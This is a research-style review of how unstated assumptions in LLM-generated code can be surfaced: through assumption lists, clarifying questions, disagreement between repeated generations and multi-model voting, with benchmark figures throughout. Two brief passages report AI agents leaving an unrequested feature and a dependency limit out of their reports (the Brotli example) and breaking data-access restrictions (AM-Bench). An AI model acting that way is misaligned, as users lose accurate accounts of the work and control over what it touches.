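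Larger models also miss many mismatches between a description and its code. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) gave 22 models research papers and their published code, mostly from machine learning. The dataset includes 92 real discrepancies that researchers had reported. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 percent of them. The models had particular trouble when the code did something important that the paper did not mention. The unrequested cuts are the same kind of mismatch.

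A more suspicious reviewer finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had GPT-5.6 Terra review SciCode solutions eight times each and counted a solution as flagged if any review reported an error. It flagged 88 percent of the faulty solutions but also 69 percent of the correct ones, partly because it faulted solutions to a single step for not solving the whole problem. When the instructions named the function that the code had to provide, the figures fell to 73 and 36 percent. Because SciCode has defects, some of the solutions counted as faulty may have been correct. Hammad and Nojiri's table covers only known errors, so it gives no false-alarm rate for their critique.

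Dong also tested auditors on short Python functions, and the first three groups missed 57 of the 110 faulty ones in every reading. Two language models later judged that the specifications for 44 of those 57 did not determine the behaviour that the hidden tests expected. This count is tentative because one of the two models was the agent that had run the study. If it is roughly right, many of these faults arose where the model filled a gap in the request, so a reviewer cannot find them by comparing the code with the request. Someone has to ask the user what was intended, preferably before the model writes the code.

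Physicists can also close such gaps by writing the request in a formal language. *Analysis Preservation and Reproducibility in Collider Physics* (2026) describes the Analysis Description Language, in which a text file defines objects, variables and cuts in separate blocks, and the program CutLang runs the file directly. The physicist can define "selected jets" once and refer to them by name in the veto. If a language model translates an English request into this format, it may still pick the wrong jets, but a physicist can check that choice in a short text file instead of searching 300 lines of Python.

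## Everyday functions: asking a model to list what it assumed

Code doesn't need to involve physics to contain unstated assumptions. Wu gives an example based on a common interview question: pick two integers from a list so that their sum equals a given target. GPT-4o answered with a seven-line function of a standard type, which looks roughly like this:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
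    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        if target - x in seen:
            return [seen[target - x], i]
        seen[x] = i
    return []
```

The function goes through the list once and keeps a dictionary of the numbers it has passed and their positions. For each new number, it checks whether the dictionary contains a number that adds to it to make the target. Given the list [4, 1, 7, 8] and the target 9, it returns [1, 3], the positions of 1 and 8 (Python counts from zero).

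Wu finds four choices in these seven lines that the request does not mention:

- The function returns the positions of the two numbers, not the numbers themselves.
- It assumes that there is only one valid pair and returns the first one it finds.
- If there is no valid pair, it returns an empty list instead of raising an error.
- It uses a dictionary, which takes more memory than comparing every pair but is faster on long lists.

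The last choice can also change the answer. In the list [1, 4, 5, 8], two pairs add up to 9. The dictionary version returns [1, 2], the positions of 4 and 5, because it reaches the 5 before the 8. A program that compared every pair in order would start with the 1 and return [0, 3]. A user who sees only "uses a dictionary for speed" on a list of assumptions would have no reason to expect a different answer.

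### Six categories, none of them for physics

Wu's tool, AssumptionMiner, has a language model write such a list for any short piece of code. It sorts the assumptions into six categories:

| Category | Example of a choice | Tasks with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Whether the list may be empty | 86% |
| Error policy | What to return if no pair exists | 81% |
| Performance | Whether to save time or memory | 76% |
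| Data format | Whether to return positions or values | 75% |
| Persistence | Whether to keep data in memory or in a database | 4% |
| Security | How to store passwords | 3% |

The percentages come from Wu's own collection of 180 tasks. Security and persistence are rare there because few of the tasks involve passwords or stored data, but a mistake in either can do much more damage than a badly chosen return format.

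None of the six categories is specifically for units, constants or physical formulas. In the stopping-distance function from the first section, "speed is in metres per second" could pass as an assumption about the input, but the dry, level road and the driver's instant reaction don't fit any category. AssumptionMiner's prompt requires one of the six labels for every assumption, so a model would have to mislabel these or leave them out. Wu found that the categories covered every task in the collection, which consists of general programming exercises, but does not claim that they are complete.

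### From a list to a changed line

AssumptionMiner first has a model write the code. It then sends the request and the code back to a model with a prompt in two phases. In the first phase, the model reasons about every decision in the code that the request did not require and names a realistic alternative to each. In the second, it turns the results into records with fixed fields. For the two-number function, one record might read:

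```
category:      data format
description:   returns the positions of the two numbers
rationale:     usual answer to this interview question
alternatives:  return the numbers themselves
confidence:    0.9
severity:      medium
```

The tool then links each record to lines of code, by default without a language model. It parses the code and selects the kinds of statement that suit the record's category, such as assignments for performance choices. It keeps the statements that contain a word from the record's description or alternatives, and narrows long passages to the lines with the matching words.

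This method depends on the code containing the same words as the record. The word "dictionary" does not appear in the two-number function, and neither "friction" nor "road" appears in `v**2 / (2 * 0.7 * 9.81)`.

The user sees the records as cards next to the code and can accept, edit or reject each one. If the user changes "positions" to "numbers", the tool sends the model the linked lines, up to five lines on either side, and the old and new descriptions. It then inserts the model's answer into the program. Here, only the fifth line needs to change, to `return [target - x, x]`.

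### Scoring a list of assumptions

Of Wu's 180 tasks, 150 are short Python exercises from HumanEval and MBPP. Wu wrote the other 30 for the study and deliberately left at least two important choices unstated in each request. The solutions average 10.7 lines.

GPT-4o wrote the reference lists using the same prompt as the tool. The lists contain 676 assumptions, two to five per task. Two developers, one of them Wu, checked the 111 assumptions for the 30 new tasks. They removed two and corrected the category of eight, which left 109 verified by people.

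Wu compares a model's list with the reference list using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's items that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference items that the model found. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in the two lists.

Suppose a model lists five assumptions about the two-number function, and the reference has four. Two of the five correctly identify the positions and the dictionary, one says that text in the list would raise an error, and two are about the input. If only the category has to match, the assumption about text counts, because the reference contains error-policy items. That makes three matches, a precision of 3/5, a recall of 3/4 and an F1 of 6/9, or 0.67. If the decision itself has to match, the assumption about text doesn't count, and F1 falls to 4/9, or 0.44.

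| Method | Precision | Recall | F1, same category | F1, same decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.864 | 0.905 | 0.884 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.797 | 0.753 | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.814 | 0.732 | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.810 | 0.468 | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| Qwen 32B and DeepSeek combined | 0.810 | 0.823 | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| Comments in the code only | 0.312 | 0.176 | 0.225 | 0.079 |
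| Hand-written rules | 0.476 | 0.044 | 0.081 | 0.019 |

The precision and recall figures are based on matching categories. The combined method keeps at most one assumption per category, so for the two-number function it would always drop one of the two error-policy choices.

The best open-model score, 0.816, is weak evidence that the models understood the code. Four of the categories each appear in at least three quarters of the tasks. A program that listed one assumption from each of these four categories for every task, without reading the code, would make 720 guesses. By Wu's frequencies, about 572 of them would match, giving an F1 of 0.82.

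The stricter score of 0.66 is better evidence, because generic guesses are unlikely to match the actual decisions. It is approximate, though, because software counts two descriptions as the same decision if their wording is similar enough. Wu set the similarity threshold using 30 pairs judged by hand, and the software's results matched 24 of those judgements. On the stricter score, combining the two models barely improved on Qwen 32B alone.

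GPT-4o's scores have a different problem, since they compare its lists with lists it also wrote. Even so, it reached only 0.806 on the stricter measure. The imperfect wording comparison may explain some of the gap, but the result also suggests that the same model does not always list the same decisions when given the same prompt.

### What neither model noticed

The two developers judged the entries on GPT-4o's lists but were not asked to look for missing ones. Recall therefore measures the share of the assumptions GPT-4o noticed that a model also finds. If a better model reported that the dictionary affects which pair the function returns, the scoring might count this as a mistake. A model can also match the reference list perfectly when both omit the same assumption. For example, GPT-4o left the fixed pivot off its list for the pendulum.

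All four of Wu's models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence, though on different tasks. In that study, Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, made 40 changes to single functions in six Python projects and briefly explained each one. A model then extracted the decisions mentioned in each explanation. Separately, Opus 5 reviewed the request and the changed code without seeing the explanation.

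Together the two lists contained 262 decisions. Of these, 57 appeared on both lists, 89 only in the agent's explanation and 116 only in the review. The review of the code therefore found many decisions that the agent had not mentioned, but missed more than half of those the agent had reported.

The small overlap allows a rough estimate of how many decisions both missed. The review found 57 of the agent's 146 decisions, or 39 percent. If it also found 39 percent of all decisions, its 173 findings imply a total of about 443, so roughly 180 were on neither list. This estimate could be too high, because the software merged entries by comparing their wording and may have missed some matches, or too low, because two reviews by the same model are likely to miss the same decisions. The 262 decisions also include unrequested additions and work the agent chose to skip, so not all of them are unstated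 assumptions in Wu's sense.

A decision can also appear in a report without the user realising that there was a choice. Without special instructions, Claude Code's reports mentioned 70 decisions, but only two of those entries explained what the request had left open, what the agent had chosen and what else it could have done. With a plugin designed by Fang and colleagues, 31 of 67 entries did. Opus 5 graded the entries, so the exact figures depend on its judgement.

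In one demonstration, an agent was asked to add support for Brotli, a compression format, to the Python library Requests. The agent reported that the library would use Brotli when available. It did not mention that Brotli needs version 1.25 of another package, while Requests still accepted version 1.21.1. Users with a version older than 1.25 would get neither Brotli nor a warning. The agent had also enabled a second compression format that nobody had requested. The plugin reported both points in 90 seconds for $0.17. Writing the code had taken 40 seconds and cost $0.47.

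### Changing an assumption after the fact

To be useful for revisions, a record has to point to the right lines. Wu tested whether the tool selected the right lines for the 109 verified assumptions. The score is the number of lines in both the tool's selection and the reference, divided by the number in at least one of them. A score of at least 0.5 counts as correct. If the reference is line 5 alone, selecting lines 4 and 5 scores 0.5 and is correct, but selecting lines 3 to 5 scores 1/3 and is not.

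AssumptionMiner's standard method made narrower selections on average than a plain keyword search, but it pointed to the right lines for 56.9 percent of the assumptions, compared with 60.6 percent for the search. The best version of AssumptionMiner, in which Qwen 32B chose the lines, was right for 64.2 percent.

For the revision test, Wu took the most serious assumption in each of the 180 tasks, replaced it with the first alternative in its record and had GPT-4o update the code. The edit distance is the number of single-character edits between the old and new versions, divided by the length of the longer one:

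| How the code was changed | Edit distance | Programs that still compiled |
|---|---|---|
| New request written by hand | 0.574 | 100% |
| Whole function regenerated | 0.549 | 100% |
| Model edits the full code | 0.306 | 100% |
| AssumptionMiner | 0.244 | 83.3% |

AssumptionMiner made the smallest changes, but one program in six no longer compiled, usually because a change to one part of the code made another part invalid. In a login program, for example, switching to a stronger method of scrambling passwords broke the connection to the code that handles a wrong password.

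Compiling is also a weak test, and Wu did not check whether the revised programs did what the new assumption required. Suppose a user wants the two-number function to sort the list instead of using a dictionary. Sorting moves the numbers, so unless the return statement changes too, the program will still compile and give normal-looking answers, but it will report positions in the sorted list rather than the original one.

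The short tasks also make it hard to tell how well targeted changes would work in larger programs. In a function of about eleven lines, the selection plus five lines on either side can cover nearly all of the code. Having the model edit the full code kept changes almost as limited and never broke the syntax, so it seems the safer choice for functions of this length.

### Asking questions first

An alternative is to have the model ask about missing details before it writes any code. Wu compared the two approaches in a preliminary test on the 30 new tasks. The two-phase prompt scored an F1 of 0.59, a simpler request for a list of assumptions scored 0.41, and questions written before the code scored 0.37.

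This comparison favours lists because the reference contains decisions found in finished code. A sensible question about a choice that code never had to make therefore counts as an error. A better test would be whether asking questions leads to a correct program.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, ran such a test on 100 tasks based on paid freelance projects. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client for as long as it wanted. It then wrote the software without further help. The table shows the share of tasks that passed every test:

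| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models that could ask questions, passing 67 percent of the tasks. Part of the large improvement probably comes from learning basic facts that no model could guess, such as how the client wants to start the program and what its output should look like. The instructions told the agents to ask about these.

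Models ask much less on their own. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, most models asked the user for input on fewer than 20 percent of turns. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on short programming problems from *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), which lists the key questions to ask about each incomplete request. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 asked only 15 percent of those questions.

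Fang and colleagues' own method generates many questions and keeps those whose answers would change the program's behaviour. It raised the share of key questions asked to 37 percent, but the share of correct programs rose only from 62.5 to 64.6 percent. Two possible reasons are that the method still missed most of the key questions and that GPT-5.5 often guesses the usual answer correctly without asking.

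Asking also makes work for the user. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, studied an agent that turns an engineer's description of a mechanical part into a problem for design software. With answers drawn from a stored reference, the agent corrected all its remaining errors on 50 descriptions. But it also asked questions about descriptions that were already complete, and a real engineer might lose patience or give less accurate answers.

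Having a model ask questions misses the same assumptions as having it list them, because a model won't ask about something it hasn't noticed. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred different parts of 48 task descriptions and gave them to five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3. When a restriction was unclear or missing, such as a ban on opening protected data, the models finished the task almost as often as with the original descriptions, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell by 73 percentage points. Huang and colleagues estimate that most of these violations would still have occurred if the models' questions had been answered.

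### Right assumptions, wrong code

A model can also identify an assumption correctly and still write code that contradicts it. Jahan and Wang (2025), in *How Does ChatGPT Make Assumptions When Creating Erroneous Programs?*, presented at the software engineering conference ASE 2025, tried to separate this from other failures. They gave a GPT-4o model the 164 HumanEval tasks. For each one, it named up to three pieces of missing information and its current assumption about each. It also wrote the program, and 17 of the programs failed their tests:

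| Cause of the failure | Programs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption that the model had raised | 4 | Ignored minus signs when adding up the digits of a number |
| Wrong assumption that it had not raised | 3 | Took "digits" to include numbers above 9 |
| Right assumption, wrong code | 5 | Planned to replace leading and trailing spaces, but the code ignored them |
| Other programming error | 5 | Returned the smallest matching position instead of the largest |

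Each of the first three causes needs a different remedy. Asking the user about minus signs would have fixed the program. A question or a list would not have helped with "digits", because the model detected nothing unclear. The assumption about spaces was correct, so asking the user would only have confirmed it, and the remedy is to check the code against the list. Jahan and Wang suggest having the same model or another one do this.

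They attribute 12 of the 17 failures, or 71 percent, to assumptions that the model got wrong or implemented wrongly. This count is too high, because some of the "assumptions" were already in the request. For example, one task includes the rule that the first digit of a negative number is negative. The model listed this rule and then broke it, so it failed to follow the request rather than filling a gap in it wrongly. The sample is also small, and the model is old.

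The study also examined only the assumptions behind the 17 failures. With three assumptions listed per task, a user would have had to read 492 to find the five wrong ones behind the four failures in the table's first row. But all four failures involved the first or second assumption listed, so reading the first two for each task would have been enough.

SWE-Clar has more recent evidence that a model can understand a requirement and still write code that doesn't meet it. Each model answered questions about what the client wanted in a separate run from the one in which it wrote the software. For 6 to 8 percent of the requirements, depending on the model, the answer was correct but the code failed that requirement's tests.

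### Building a program in which the assumption holds

It is easy to accept an assumption such as "the input is valid" without thinking about what it allows. In *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make such assumptions concrete by having a model write the missing code around them and then running the result.

Models usually see only part of a program. Suppose a C function saves the address of a record's numbers, fills the record with zeros and then returns the first number. If the record contains the numbers themselves, the result is always zero. If it contains only the address of numbers stored elsewhere, clearing the record doesn't change them, and the result can be anything. Someone who sees the function but not the record's definition can't tell which case applies.

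Liu and colleagues define a completion as any program that contains the visible fragment and adds the missing context. A completion model is the set of completions that someone is willing to consider. Under completion semantics, the theory built on these terms, a claim about the fragment is true or false only relative to such a set. "This code has a bug" means that the bug occurs in at least one acceptable completion, and "this code is safe" means that it occurs in none. Two reviewers who accept different completions can therefore disagree even if both reason correctly.

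Their tool, WitGen, tests claims of the first kind. Given a fragment and a reported bug, an agent running GPT-5.4 writes the missing code and an input that should trigger the bug. A compiler and a separate error detector then check whether the bug occurs. The agent gets up to three attempts and is instructed to add only code it considers plausible.

| Reports | Number | Realistic program found | Unrealistic program found | Nothing found |
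|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known security flaws | 50 | 43 | 0 | 7 |
| Real faults in contest programs | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| False AI-written reports about curl | 12 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| False reports about contest programs | 15 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The 11 unrealistic programs are useful because they show the assumptions behind the false reports. One report concerned a small function in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, that writes a character into a block of memory and moves to the next position. WitGen built a program that reserves space for one character and calls the function twice, which overflows the memory. The curl developers had rejected the report because the function's callers always check the available space first. The disagreement was only about whether the function or its callers have to check, much like the dispute over negative list lengths in the section on control programs.

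When Liu and colleagues added the missing condition to each of these 11 prompts, the tool no longer found a program that triggered the bug. They chose the conditions themselves to match what counted as valid to the developers or in the test set, so this result confirms which assumption caused each disagreement, but not that a user would have known what to add. Failing to find such a program also doesn't prove that the code is safe, as the seven missed security flaws show.

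The same idea works for an item on Wu's list. "Returns an empty list if there is no pair" sounds harmless until someone writes a plausible caller:

```python
i, j = two_sum([1, 2], 10)
```

No two numbers in this list add up to 10, so the function returns an empty list. Python then stops with an error because it needs two values. The user can now decide whether such a call could happen in the real program.

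A silent bug is harder to demonstrate this way. It is just as easy to write a program that passes a speed in km/h to `stopping_distance`, but the error detector won't report anything unless someone has added a check on the result, such as a maximum plausible distance.

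## Repeated generation: using disagreement to expose a choice

Repeated generation can reveal assumptions that a model would neither list nor ask about, because it compares what programs do. A user sends the same request to a model several times, runs all the programs on the same inputs and compares the outputs. Language models pick their words partly at random, so if a request leaves a choice open, the programs may implement different options. When the outputs differ, either the request allows more than one reading or some programs are wrong.

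The comparison also gives the user a concrete question to answer. For the two-number function in the previous section, given the list [4, 1, 7, 8] and the target 9, a program that returns positions produces [1, 3], while one that returns the numbers themselves produces [1, 8]. Not every input reveals the difference. With the list [0, 1, 5] and the target 1, both programs return [0, 1].

### From disagreement to a minimum error rate

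Suppose 60 percent of a model's programs return positions and 40 percent return values. On an input that separates the two readings, the chance that two randomly chosen programs disagree is:

0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

If only one reading is correct, this figure sets a minimum for the model's error rate, even if nobody knows which reading it is. Call the two programs A and B. Whenever their outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, so:

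P(A and B differ) ≤ P(A is wrong) + P(B is wrong)

Both programs come from the same model and the same request, so they have the same error rate, E. The disagreement rate of 0.48 is therefore at most 2E, and E is at least 24 percent. The true error rate is 40 percent if positions are correct and 60 percent if values are. The minimum is far below both because 2E also counts pairs in which both programs are wrong, and here those pairs agree.

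The argument fails if both readings satisfy the request. If the user would accept either positions or values, the error rate is zero even though two programs disagree 48 percent of the time. If the user wanted positions but forgot to say so, the minimum error rate still holds when the programs are judged by what the user wanted, but the remedy is to specify positions in the request.

The rate of disagreement also does not measure its size. If 60 percent of stopping-distance programs used 9.81 for gravity and 40 percent used 9.8, an exact comparison would again give a disagreement rate of 48 percent, although the results would differ by only six centimetres at 100 km/h. Comparisons of physical quantities therefore need a tolerance.

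### Incoherence as a measure of error

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) developed this argument into a measure that needs no reference answer, in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, a paper at the AI conference AAAI. A model's incoherence on a task is the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a randomly generated input. Its error is the probability that a generated program's output differs from a correct program's. The researchers prove that incoherence is at most twice the error.

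A model with no error on a task therefore has no incoherence, so the measure never raises a false alarm. But the proof assumes that each task has exactly one correct behaviour, so the guarantee does not cover requests that leave a choice open.

Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have surpassed. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in two collections of short Python exercises, and the researchers compared the programs on about 1,000 inputs per task. These are the averages across the models:

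| | MBPP (426 tasks) | HumanEval (164 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with errors on which programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
| Average error on all tasks | 30% | 11% |
| Average error on tasks without disagreement | 19% | 5% |
| Rank correlation with reference-based scores | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The last row gives the correlation between two rankings of the models, one by how often their programs disagreed and one by how often the programs differed from the reference. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

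The method misses about a third of the tasks with errors, but the rankings still agree closely because it misses a similar share for different models. On MBPP, it detected 69 percent of these tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72 percent for GPT-4o and 70 percent for the much smaller Ministral 8B. Incoherence is therefore better for comparing models than for approving a particular program.

Generating more programs per task exposes more errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task detected 40 percent of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72 percent and 50 detected 81 percent. The cost rose from about $2 to $9 and then $44. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, from 0.2 to 1 increased detection from 54 to 81 percent at almost no extra cost.

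### When every program makes the same choice

If every stopping-distance program assumes metres per second, all of them will return 728 m for an input of 100. However many programs the user generates, comparing them will show no disagreement about units and will not suggest that the user meant km/h.

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, use the term *semantic collapse* for cases where all the programs generated from a request behave identically on the test inputs. The collapse is benign if the shared behaviour is what the user intended and detrimental if it is not. The outputs look equally consistent in both cases.

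One MBPP task is to find the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number, but the tests check for the largest integer. For the list [3, 7.5, "a"], every program would return 7.5, while the intended answer is 3. The model filled a gap in the request with a reasonable reading that the task's author didn't want.

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B, none of them current, on 378 MBPP tasks, 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each model attempted the original tasks and versions with deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions. The original tests defined the intended behaviour in both cases. The main comparison used ten programs per task.

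The vaguer descriptions increased disagreement on average, by a factor of about 2.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on 50 to 73 percent of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of change, all ten programs still behaved identically. On 23 to 55 percent of the altered tasks, they behaved identically and were wrong. With the original descriptions, detrimental collapse affected at least 10 percent of MBPP tasks, at least 3 percent of HumanEval tasks and 18 to 32 percent of LiveCodeBench problems.

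The LiveCodeBench problems are hard and come with detailed descriptions, so many of those collapses probably come from repeated programming errors rather than gaps in the request. Making the descriptions vaguer hardly changed the rate.

These results are consistent with those of Valentin and colleagues, whose method also missed about a third of the tasks with errors. Disagreement between programs is good evidence that something needs attention, but errors are still possible, though less likely, when the programs agree. This limitation matters more for unstated assumptions, because leaving information out of a request often leads the programs to give the same wrong answer.

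Ten programs are also a small sample. If a model would use an alternative reading in 26 percent of its programs, there is a 5 percent chance (0.74¹⁰) that none of the ten uses it. For a reading used in 1 percent of programs, keeping the chance of missing it at 5 percent takes about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even then, a reading that the model never uses would not appear.

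The test inputs can also reflect the same assumption. When the researchers replaced the benchmarks' inputs with 1,000 generated ones per task, detrimental collapse became up to 14 percent more common on most of the altered benchmarks, but it fell by almost half on LiveCodeBench.

### Clarifying questions based on disagreement

Some tools ask the user a question when the generated programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1 mini. If the programs it wrote disagreed, the model asked about the difference, and another language model with access to the intended behaviour answered in place of the user. This continued until all the programs agreed.

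| Altered benchmark | Correct without questions | Correct after questions | Wrong without any question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 31.9% |

The questions helped on every benchmark, but results on the altered MBPP tasks stayed far below the 75.8 percent the model achieved with the original descriptions. The last column shows the tasks on which the tool asked no questions because the programs agreed on a wrong answer from the start.

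Resolving a disagreement can also leave an error that all the programs share. Suppose all the stopping-distance programs wrongly expect metres per second but handle negative speeds differently. Once the user answers the tool's question about negative speeds, the programs will agree but still use the wrong unit.

### Rewriting a formula in the request

Another way to look for a hidden choice is to reword the request without changing its meaning. Mathematical formulas suit this well because it is easy to check that two of them are equivalent.

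Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*, rewrote formulas in requests for C programs. One request was for all b-digit numbers that are the b-th power of a natural number. When the formula was x = aᵇ, GPT-4o's program correctly calculated x as aᵇ. When it was the equivalent x + b = aᵇ + b, the program calculated x as aᵇ + b. For a = 4 and b = 2, the first program gives 16 and the second gives 18, which is not a square. Because equivalent formulas give the model no choice about the value of x, a user who sees this difference knows that at least one of the programs is wrong.

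In their main experiment, Sarker and colleagues used 33 requests and applied up to five successive rewrites to each formula. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and CodeLlama, giving some of them extra instructions to reason first, and compared each program with a reference solution on 100 random inputs. On average, 84 percent of the programs were correct when the model only had to translate the formula into code, but only 43 percent were correct when it had to work with the formula, for example by integrating it.

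Automatically simplifying the formula before sending the request raised the average from 54 to 74 percent. The reasoning model o4-mini lost only about 2 percent under the most damaging rewrites, so this weakness may matter much less for current models.

One of the requests also contains an error that such rewriting cannot find. It gives Newton's law of gravitation as F = 9.8ab/d² and calls 9.8 the gravitational constant. That number is the acceleration due to gravity at the Earth's surface in m/s²; the gravitational constant is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in SI units. Equivalent rewrites keep the wrong constant, so all the programs can match one another and the reference while calculating a force about 150 billion times too large.

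### Why a vaguer request sometimes works better

Changing the wording can also improve a program, even when the new request contains less information. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, gave ten models, from CodeLlama 7B to Claude Sonnet 4, original and altered versions of 164 HumanEval tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. In one set of changes, they replaced specific words and names with vaguer ones. In another, they removed a single constraint, such as the maximum size of an input. The table gives the average number of tasks per model that changed from failing to passing ("fixed") or from passing to failing ("broken"):

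| Change | HumanEval: fixed | HumanEval: broken | LiveCodeBench: fixed | LiveCodeBench: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | 7.9 | 19.5 | 41.1 | 43.0 |
| One constraint removed | 4.7 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 38.7 |

HumanEval descriptions are short, so losing a detail usually makes the generated code worse. LiveCodeBench problems also include worked examples, limits and format descriptions, which often repeat the missing information. The fixes nearly offset the new failures there.

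Akli and colleagues propose that some words and constraints mislead the model by cueing a familiar solution that does not fit the problem. Without these cues, they suggest, the model has to work from the problem itself.

In one example, the task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network without loops. The trip can start and end in any city. The correct answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest route between two cities. Suppose roads of 2, 3 and 4 km meet in one city. The total is 9 km and the longest route is 3 + 4 = 7 km, so the shortest trip is 18 − 7 = 11 km. With the original request, the model subtracted only the longest single road, which gives 14 km. After the researchers removed the line that limited road lengths to 10⁹, the model used the correct formula. They suggest that the limit, together with a warning about overflow, had led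 the model to use the wrong formula.

In another example, the user exchanges each country's currency for the next country's. The model worked backwards from the last country, so it exchanged each country's money before the money from earlier exchanges had arrived. When the request described "resources" and "entities" instead, the model worked forwards and got the right answer. Akli and colleagues think the word "currency" suggested a standard financial calculation.

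The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers emphasise 47 LiveCodeBench problems that improved for at least two models and got worse for none, 33 of them with vaguer wording, but chance could produce a similar number. With vaguer wording, a typical model improved on about 4 percent of the problems and got worse on about as many. If these changes were spread randomly across the problems, about 40 problems would improve for at least two of the ten models and get worse for none. The evidence for misleading cues is therefore mainly the researchers' reading of individual programs, and they describe the study as exploratory.

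Leaving facts out of a request because of this finding would be a mistake, especially since most everyday requests are closer in length to HumanEval's. It is safer to write a second version that keeps all the facts but replaces specialised words with neutral ones, and then compare the resulting programs. If a particular word triggers the shared assumption, the comparison may reveal a choice that repeating the original request would not.

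### Different models with the same mistakes

Using several models should help if their defaults differ. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes how a second model, tried only to save money, exposed a silent bug in a code translation that had already passed its checks, when the two models' programs behaved differently on one unit of code. The paper treats agreement between models as weak evidence, because models share training data and defaults.

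In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment to measure how much models' failures overlap. In the original, 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program and often failed on the same inputs. The 2026 study replaced the programmers with coding agents running models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since surpassed. The agents produced 48 programs that passed an entry test, written in three programming languages.

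On a million random inputs, 27 of the programs made no errors. Two or more of the other 21 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

Most of the shared failures came from the specification's check on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, the circle through (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain all three points. This mistake appeared in programs from different agents and in different languages.

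Ron and colleagues' counts imply that 16 of the 48 programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If a user picks three of the 48 at random, the chance that at least two come from this group is about 25 percent, and the wrong answer then wins a majority vote. The chance that all three do is only about 3 percent. Investigating any disagreement is therefore safer than accepting the majority's answer.

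Even so, voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several ways of making programs more varied. Twelve models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, solved 224 contest problems in five languages. The researchers calculated how much majority voting among three programs would improve reliability if failures were independent, and then how much of that improvement it achieved:

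| What varied between the three programs | Same for all three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instruction | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models made the largest difference. Varying the instruction style had little effect, even though one style asked for unconventional solutions. Even the best pair of models was slightly less reliable than the best single model. Some of the apparent variety was superficial. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures had the same cause.

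*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reasoning problems without code. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for answers from the same model, 0.52 for models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Switching to another family therefore made shared errors less common but far from rare.

These studies mostly measure shared mistakes on tasks with one right answer. Nogueira and colleagues excluded problems that allowed several valid outputs. Models might differ either more or less often when a request leaves a choice open. For a strong convention, such as metres per second for speed in a physics formula, another model would very likely make the same choice.

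### Forcing a second reading

Changing how the model expresses its answer can expose a choice that repetition does not. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a HumanEval task that asks whether a word, or any rotation of it (such as "bca" for "abc"), appears inside another word. The request doesn't specify the result when the word to be rotated is empty. When Qwen3.6-Flash wrote formal specifications for the task in two different languages, its answers were consistent within each language, but they mostly required "true" for the empty word in one language and "false" in the other.

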